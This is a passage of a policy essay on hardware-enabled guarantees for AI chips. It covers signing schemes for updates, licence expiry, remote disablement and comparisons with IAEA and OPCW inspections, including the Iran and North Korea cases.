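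The duplicate might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, or from $1,500 to $3,000 for a $30,000 chip. More seriously, either bloc could stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Duplication therefore protects well against false reports but poorly against sabotage, which is what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the cases for the other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make the cases hard to open. They reject the same arrangement for the processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw that restricts the other's chips.

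Random choice offers more protection against a rigged device. Suppose a host builds ten information barriers. The inspector picks one at random to use, then takes home and dismantles four others, which have never measured a secret. If the host has rigged one of the ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector will use it and a 40 per cent chance that it will be among the four dismantled. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will have a rigged one to examine, though its flaw may still be hard to find.

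Assigning AI chips to customers at random similarly protects against a corrupted batch. Aarne and Petrie would also give independent security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. But random assignment does not help if every chip has a hidden switch, because someone who knew each chip's identity and could consult the registry of owners could still switch off only a rival's chips. The registry therefore needs protection too.

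### Who signs the updates

The programmed rules also need an author. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie describe this basic scheme:

1. During assembly, the factory stores the public keys of several major states or blocs, called approvers, in each guarantee processor.
2. Every update contains the rules and an expiry date, for example three months later.
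3. The device installs an update only if all the approvers have signed it.
4. If they cannot agree on a new update, a smaller number of them can extend the old one.

Requiring every signature protects each approver from the others, but it lets any one of them block a necessary change, so the most risk-tolerant government would in effect set the rules for everyone. Alternatively, the device could accept an update signed by any *k* of the *n* approvers.

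Suppose an update passes if at least *k* of five approvers sign it. Each approver decides independently, with a 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign a necessary update and a 20 per cent chance of signing an abusive one.

| Signatures required (*k*) | Necessary update blocked | Abusive update passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 0.05 per cent | 26 per cent |
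| 3 | 0.9 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 4 | 8.1 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

If abusive and legitimate updates are equally common, and accepting an abusive update does as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, requiring three signatures is best. Requiring four is better if accepting an abusive update does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

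However, governments do not decide independently. If three of the five are allies who always vote together, the chance that an abusive update passes when three signatures are required rises from 5.8 to 20 per cent, because the allies can approve it by themselves. When four are required, the chance rises from 0.7 to 7.2 per cent. A regime should therefore require signatures from rival blocs, because a high number of signatures gives little protection if the signatories are allies.

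States could also hold different numbers of votes. If an update needs *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. For example, if four of five votes are enough, a state with one vote cannot block an update that the other four votes support. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so the last row of the table may be the most realistic.

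### Expiry, deadlock and fallback

A veto is much more dangerous when rules expire, because an approver that could block every update could threaten to let all the world's chips lock. Letting any three of the five approvers extend the old rules largely solves this. If each approver has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, an extension would fail less than 1 per cent of the time.

If one government's signature were enough to extend a set of rules, that government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre. Chips could attest which version of the rules they were running, but the government might claim that the hidden chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's private key in a device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to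 future research.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a case that extensions do not solve. A government might discover how to free its own chips from the limits and then veto the update that would fix the flaw. Its rivals would stay bound by rules that no longer applied to it. They accept that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. Requiring fewer approvals for security fixes would reduce the danger, but the parties would then argue about whether a proposed change was a fix or a new rule.

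A guaranteed set of fallback permissions would reduce how much a country loses when it is outvoted. This would probably satisfy a country that mainly wants to run hospitals and businesses. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept the permissions as a long-term substitute for their own advanced research. Aarne and Petrie also think the guarantee would be very hard to build into early versions of the device.

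They also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. Owners would then know from the start the strictest rules the device could ever impose on them. But regulators would have to begin with strict rules, because they could never add a restriction after discovering a new danger.

### Inspection by consent

The IAEA and the OPCW cannot switch off a reactor or a chemical plant, and their inspectors need a government's cooperation to enter the country. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and Iran removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022. Each time, the agency lost information, but the facilities could keep working.

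The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have even more freedom, because they offer civilian material for inspection voluntarily and, as VCDNP notes, can withdraw it when they choose. The Trilateral Initiative would have made submissions for inspection irreversible, which may help explain why neither the United States nor Russia signed an agreement.

Chips that only report on their work would fit this tradition. A government that no longer trusted the system could stop sending reports and accept the political consequences. If the chips needed licences that expire, a government that left would lose the use of them unless it could replace them or break the limits. This makes a government's promise to follow the rules more credible, but governments will want much stronger proof that nobody can misuse the device before they agree to it. A regime between rivals would therefore probably have to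 start with reporting alone.

### Privacy, sovereignty and abuse

Owners may object that a device with access to all their data will expose trade secrets. Aarne and Petrie reply that the device would support only deliberate verification, in which the owner always knows what claim the device is making and can refuse to make it. This is a good reply for chips that only report. If owners would lose an operating licence by refusing, the choice is much less free, and the design would have to limit what the authorities may ask.

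A government could also misuse the device against its own citizens, for example by refusing licences to a political opponent's company. Aarne and Petrie would keep such controls off personal phones and computers and write protections into national law. They also suggest accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that an owner would lose the use of a chip only if all of them refused. But any one of those states could also license a smuggler, so this arrangement would weaken the export control.

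Smaller countries may see the scheme as a way for the powerful to keep their lead. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) cite a French government commission that accused President Biden's AI order of reinforcing American dominance. They also expect newer AI powers such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates to be wary of American-led rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a seat as a collective approver. They also point out that the United States already restricts chips without giving buyers any vote, so a shared system could give those buyers more say than they have now. That argument is strong for countries that must import chips, but much weaker for China, which makes its own.

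The few countries that make advanced chips could also abandon the agreement by producing chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie reply that this would take time, giving others a chance to react, and that governments could spread the supply chain so that no bloc could make chips alone. Spreading the supply chain looks unrealistic, because the United States and China are both spending heavily to depend less on foreign factories.

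### American law

Even a domestic scheme would raise legal questions in the United States. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be, how they would protect the information they collect, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or property rights. They suggest collecting only snapshots of a model's weights, or only whether training crossed a threshold, and leaving out the training data. But the weights are often a developer's most valuable secret, so collecting a cryptographic fingerprint of them would be safer.

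Courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to weaken its own security. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued that the government had no authority to demand this. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, and the case ended without a ruling on the question.

That request relied on a general law from 1789. If Congress expressly required a security feature in AI chips, that would remove much of the doubt about the government's authority, though companies could still challenge the requirement under the Constitution. The chemical treaty offers a partial model for inspections. If an American company refuses a routine visit, the law that implements the treaty requires officials to get a warrant. The owner of a chip that reported continuously would have no similar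 chance to refuse and have a judge decide, unless Congress created one.

Bernabei and colleagues expect some companies to resist, but note that leading AI developers have already agreed to share safety information with the US government. That cooperation would not bind foreign companies, though, and an international body could take much longer to create. The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years after the first American plan for international nuclear control.

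## Dealing with violations: detection compared with prevention

Even if every government trusts the device, some owners will try to break the rules. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can make it likely that someone notices a violation early enough for governments to respond, but they cannot stop the violation themselves. A chip that stops working when its licence expires could end a violation, but it could also stop by mistake or because another government wants to put pressure on its owner.

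### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA bases how often it inspects material largely on the material's conversion time, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with a substitute metal and made all the other components. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

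| Material | Conversion time | IAEA's usual detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection deadlines roughly follow the time needed to convert nuclear material into weapon parts, except that a prepared state with a stock of metal could finish the parts weeks before the IAEA expected to notice. The deadlines also leave no time for governments to decide how to respond after inspectors raise the alarm.

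### From inspectors to the Security Council

An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the IAEA's director general, who informs the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board decides the state has broken its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to fix the violation and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can also stop technical aid and ask for the return of material the agency has supplied. Only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, which requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto.

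The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, within weeks after the country refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste stores. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT but imposed no penalty. Detection did help, as a 1994 deal with the United States then froze plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and the IAEA knew immediately that about 8,000 spent fuel rods were unmonitored. The Board reported the case again in February 2003, and by October North Korea said it had finished extracting the rods' plutonium. The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

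The chemical treaty has a similar process for violations. Inspectors must finish their report on a challenge inspection within 30 days. The OPCW's Executive Council can then ask the accused state to correct the problem by a set date. If the state does not, the conference of all members can suspend its rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The members first suspended a state's voting rights in April 2021, over Syrian chemical attacks dating back to 2017. The treaty has no equivalent of the IAEA's detection deadlines, and such deadlines would be hard to set because a few litres of sarin are enough for an attack.

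### Iran's unverified uranium

The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, but the United States left that deal in 2018 and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the attacks.

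The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. The agency does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

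The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The estimate is for 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), though news reports often give it as Iran's present stock. The agency cannot establish how much there is now, what form it is in or where it is. It should normally check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so by mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks.

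When the record from seals and cameras breaks, inspectors lose what they call "continuity of knowledge". They have to find and measure everything again, and they may still be unable to reconstruct what happened during the gap.

Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say there is no technical obstacle to a visit. At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to grant immediate access, which he called a legal obligation (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

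Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since the United States and Israel struck again in February 2026, but its refusal would also hide any diversion. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran has diverted the uranium, though outsiders can't rule it out. Bombing damaged the enrichment plants faster than any vote could have, but it left inspectors knowing much less about the uranium.

### When a licence runs out

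If a licensing authority is deadlocked over a violation, the violator's chips stop when their licences expire, whereas a violator's centrifuges keep running while the Security Council is deadlocked.

The design of the authority can reverse this advantage. If every major state has to sign each licence, any one of them can stop a violator, but if one signature is enough, a violator needs the support of only one major state. The Security Council has the same weakness, because one permanent member's veto can protect a violator.

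Belfield proposes a slower form of pressure. Governments would halt training runs that break the rules, possibly punish the companies responsible, and deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Denying new chips doesn't disable existing ones, so someone would still have to enter the data centre and halt the run.

Suppose an owner passes a monthly check, then secretly moves 32,000 H100s to another building and starts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For this comparison, assume that the move takes no time and that inspectors need a month to confirm a violation after the chips miss a check.

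| Day | Chips that only report | Chips with a 30-day licence tied to the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | The run starts |
| 30 | The chips miss a check, with a third of the run complete | The chips miss a check and stop, with a third of the run complete |
| 60 | Inspectors report a violation, with two-thirds complete | Inspectors report a violation while the chips are idle |
| 90 | The run finishes | The chips are still idle, unless the owner has broken the lock |

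If the chips only report, governments have 60 days after the missed check to stop the run, and in this example inspectors take 30 of those days. Sanctions on Iran came more than a year after the IAEA Board's first finding. After day 90, punishment may deter the next violator, but the owner could already have copied the model. If the chips need licences to run, governments have more time, but they must still find the chips before the owner unlocks them or sells them for parts.

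The licence period serves the same purpose as the IAEA's detection deadline, and regulators could set it the same way, by working out how long a violator would need. An owner with enough chips to finish the run within 30 days should therefore have shorter licences. With weekly licences, 100,000 H100s would stop about a quarter of the way through the run. No practical licence period is short enough to stop a small group from running a stolen model for an afternoon.

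The expiry of a licence also does not remove what the violator has already made. If Iran's centrifuges had needed licences, the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium would still exist after the licences expired. Any AI model that a chip owner had finished training would likewise still exist after the chips' licences expired.

### Wrongful shutdown

A nuclear plant usually keeps running while inspectors investigate a discrepancy. If chips stop automatically after missing a check, false alarms cost honest owners money. In the earlier example of a million exported chips, 5,000 were smuggled and 2 per cent of the others missed a monthly check. Automatic expiry would stop the smuggled chips along with about 19,900 honest ones. If half of those honest chips were doing work worth $2 an hour each, their owners would lose about $480,000 a day. The losses could be larger, because one stopped chip can interrupt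 a training run on thousands of others until the operator replaces it.

A grace period would let owners correct mistakes, but it would also give violators more time. In seven extra days, 32,000 H100s could perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far below the European threshold for a whole model's training. Regulators could give long grace periods to owners with a few chips and a good record, and short ones to owners with enough chips for a large training run.

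### Shutdown as a threat

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever controls it can threaten every country that depends on the chips. Ansari therefore rates it as needing research and development on technical grounds, but as speculative on political ones. Proposals to share control among several governments exist only in outline.

Nuclear suppliers have made similar threats. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a law in 1978 that restricted such exports if the buyer did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and in 1982 it arranged to buy the fuel from France. The threat did not make India accept full inspections, and the United States lost its influence as a supplier. A country threatened with losing its chip licences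 would also have reason to look elsewhere for chips, though it might not find any as good.

Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous case, in which a government secretly removes the controls from its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. Its rivals' chips would stop working while its own continued, unless other governments could extend the old rules.

Aarne and Petrie also consider that a veto could be useful. If advanced AI might endanger everyone, perhaps any major state should be able to stop its development. To make this tolerable, they suggest applying the veto to chips used for research, while chips that run finished models follow more permanent basic rules. But those rules would have to prevent owners from using the chips that run finished models for research, which is technically difficult.

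Regulators could also use region locking, a more limited way to disable chips, in which a chip stops working if it cannot show that it is near an approved landmark server. Aarne and Petrie point out that the server operator can then disable all the chips in a place, but not just one company's chips there. This protects a political opponent's company better than individual licences would, but it does not protect a country if the server operator turns against it.

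### Failure of the licensing service

A licensing service can also stop chips by accident if its operators neglect it. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from Ericsson, a maker of telephone equipment, cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day.

Owners can protect themselves against failures of the licensing service by renewing early. If an owner renews a 30-day licence every week, the chips always have at least 23 days left, so a three-week failure doesn't stop any chips. With one-day licences, an overnight failure could stop a whole data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of the rules last only about a month, so that engineers can fix faults quickly, and that later versions last longer once the firmware is stable. Longer-lasting versions would make the system less sensitive to failures, but a violator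 could keep using an old version for longer.

Shared control makes the service harder to abuse but adds ways for it to fail. Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen if a large training run needs a government's signature and that government does not answer. It might be objecting, or its office might be flooded. If silence counted as consent, the run could go ahead without the check, but if it counted as refusal, a broken computer could stop the work.

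### False confidence

Governments may cut inspections because they believe that the chips enforce the rules. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined attackers could create a false sense of security and delay stronger alternatives. A simple calculation shows the danger. Without a lock,

chance that a violation succeeds = 1 − (chance of timely detection × chance of an effective response)

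Suppose inspectors detect 80 per cent of violations in time and governments stop half of those. Then 60 per cent of violations succeed. Suppose also that a lock on the chips stops 70 per cent of attempts, independently of the inspectors.

| Regime | Violations that succeed | After someone publishes a way to break the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Lock only | 30 per cent | 100 per cent |
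| Both | 18 per cent | 60 per cent |

The lock looks better than the inspections while it works, but if it fails, a regulator that has dismissed its inspectors will have no safeguard left. The 18 per cent figure is also somewhat optimistic, because an attacker who breaks the lock may be able to fake the chip's reports too. Inspections that do not depend on the chip are therefore more useful than another check that uses the same key.

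### Can prevention replace inspection?

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expected on-chip checks to make registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary. It argued for prevention because punishment may be useless after an AI catastrophe. The memo assumed that every high-performance AI chip would carry the hardware for these checks and that there would be no technically viable way to bypass it, even with sophisticated physical tampering. It did not cover the security of factories and shipping.

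If all those assumptions held, the conclusion would follow. Aarne and Petrie work out what a system without a registry would need:

- devices that are perfectly tamper-proof and permanently disable themselves when attacked
- rules that always block a violation, so that nobody ever has to be punished
- no danger from chips that lack the device

They think the world might eventually meet these conditions but would be very unlikely to do so when governments first came to rely on the devices.

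Better engineering could help with the first two conditions but not with the third, because a chip without the device cannot disable or report itself. About 20 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025 with no compulsory licences, and 32,000 of them, or 0.16 per cent, are enough for the 90-day run. A country could also make new chips without the device. Inspectors would have to find these chips through sales records, visits, power use or informants, as they would if no chip had the device.

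Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors to follow chips from the factory onwards. Their proposed registry would also include some chip-making machines, and inspectors would make random visits to everything on it, for instance to check that a production line was not making unregistered chips. At the factory that makes the guarantee processors, the machines might be unable to produce any other design without authorisation from an international official.

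National intelligence agencies would look for what the registry missed. They might notice that a rival's leading AI researchers had changed their habits, investigate possible front companies, or watch industrial sites that could conceal a data centre. Aarne and Petrie cite nuclear precedents, including Israel's 2007 operation against a Syrian reactor. That example does not fit well as support for inspectors, because Israel bombed the building months before the IAEA received any information about it.

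Licences would still save inspectors some work. A government might claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site. Inspectors could spend years trying to disprove the claim, but if the missing chips could no longer get licences, the dispute would matter less. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might leave most AI computing power largely untracked and uninspected. Inspectors could then concentrate on factories, old chips and signs of tampering.

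### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement between states. Under a verification-based agreement, chips report whether their owners are following the rules but do not prevent violations. A state that breaks the rules or stops reporting faces retaliation, probably including its rivals abandoning the rules too. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

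Automatic enforcement makes a sudden exit harder, because a state wanting to leave would first have to make new chips without the enforcement device. Under a verification-based agreement, every state has large data centres that it could switch to forbidden work the same day. If one state did so, the others might follow within hours, and the resulting race could be more dangerous than if there had been no agreement.

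Automatic enforcement can fail for one state while still binding the others. If a state finds a software flaw that unlocks all its chips, its rivals remain restricted until they find a way to unlock theirs. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the violation, because their chips would not be locked.

Prevention and detection can be combined. Chips might block a few kinds of training outright, while developers of other powerful models would have to share verifiable results of safety tests. Nobody would then have to write a program that recognises every dangerous computation.

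### A model of whether states would keep their word

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when a state would break an agreement. There are two rival states or blocs. If both cooperate, each gets a value of 1. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually finds out and an unrestricted race begins. The race may end in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side wins and the loser gets 0. The agreement is stable if

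*w* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1

where *w* is the value of winning, *r* is the chance of a catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the side that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and that the race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. (Their main text has "at least" 1.5 times, but the argument only works with "at most", as in the appendix.) Under these assumptions, the agreement is stable as long as the first party to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning.

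The risk figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double this because they expect a race without coordination to be more dangerous and because they also count lesser catastrophes, such as wars. The adjustment is reasonable, but the model depends on what political leaders believe, and they may be much less worried than the researchers.

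The table gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still keep its word.

| Value of winning | 5 per cent risk | 10 per cent risk | 30 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70 per cent | 74 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 53 per cent | 56 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 3 | 35 per cent | 37 per cent | 48 per cent |

All the figures in the bottom row are below 50 per cent, so two equally matched states would both be tempted to cheat even if cheating first gave no head start. The result therefore depends heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have and states that always want more. For states that always want more, they put the value between 2 and 10.

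They also mistakenly state that the agreement is stable, whatever the chance of winning, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/*w*. Their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*w*. When winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent and the printed rule gives 67 per cent. When winning is worth 3, these figures are reversed, so the printed rule makes agreements look too stable when states value winning highly. The 74 per cent result does not depend on this rule.

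Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on prevention, provided that its checks work and it addresses the dangers that led states to sign it. Quick detection would keep the first state to cheat close to a 50 per cent chance of winning, whereas a secret way to unlock chips could raise that chance much higher. Under their assumptions, an agreement survives if the chance is 55 per cent but not if it is 85 per cent.

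They make one exception, for a case in which a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the rules for a few hours. Detection would then come too late, and automatic enforcement would be safer. They did not find this case plausible in April 2025, but that judgement becomes weaker the faster AI systems can improve or act.

In the model, the danger of a sudden collapse also makes the agreement more stable, because a higher risk of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. That may be true of two careful governments, but a false alarm could still trigger the disastrous collapse that deters them from cheating.

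Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several other simplifications. The most important is the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, when most governments would rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 per cent limit falls to 61 per cent. The model also does not include the option for a state with a very large lead to slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety, which would make cheating more attractive.

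A state that is ahead may not want to sign an agreement. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values winning at 1.5, it gains from signing only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. The state that is behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

Finally, the model allows only two choices, cooperating or cheating, and any detected violation ends the agreement. Real violations range from refusing one inspection to secretly training a forbidden AI model. North Korea and Iran both kept negotiating for years after the Board found them in breach. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement on chips could also survive a small violation if the state responsible temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections. But if its rivals discovered a secret data centre, they would wonder how many others they had missed.
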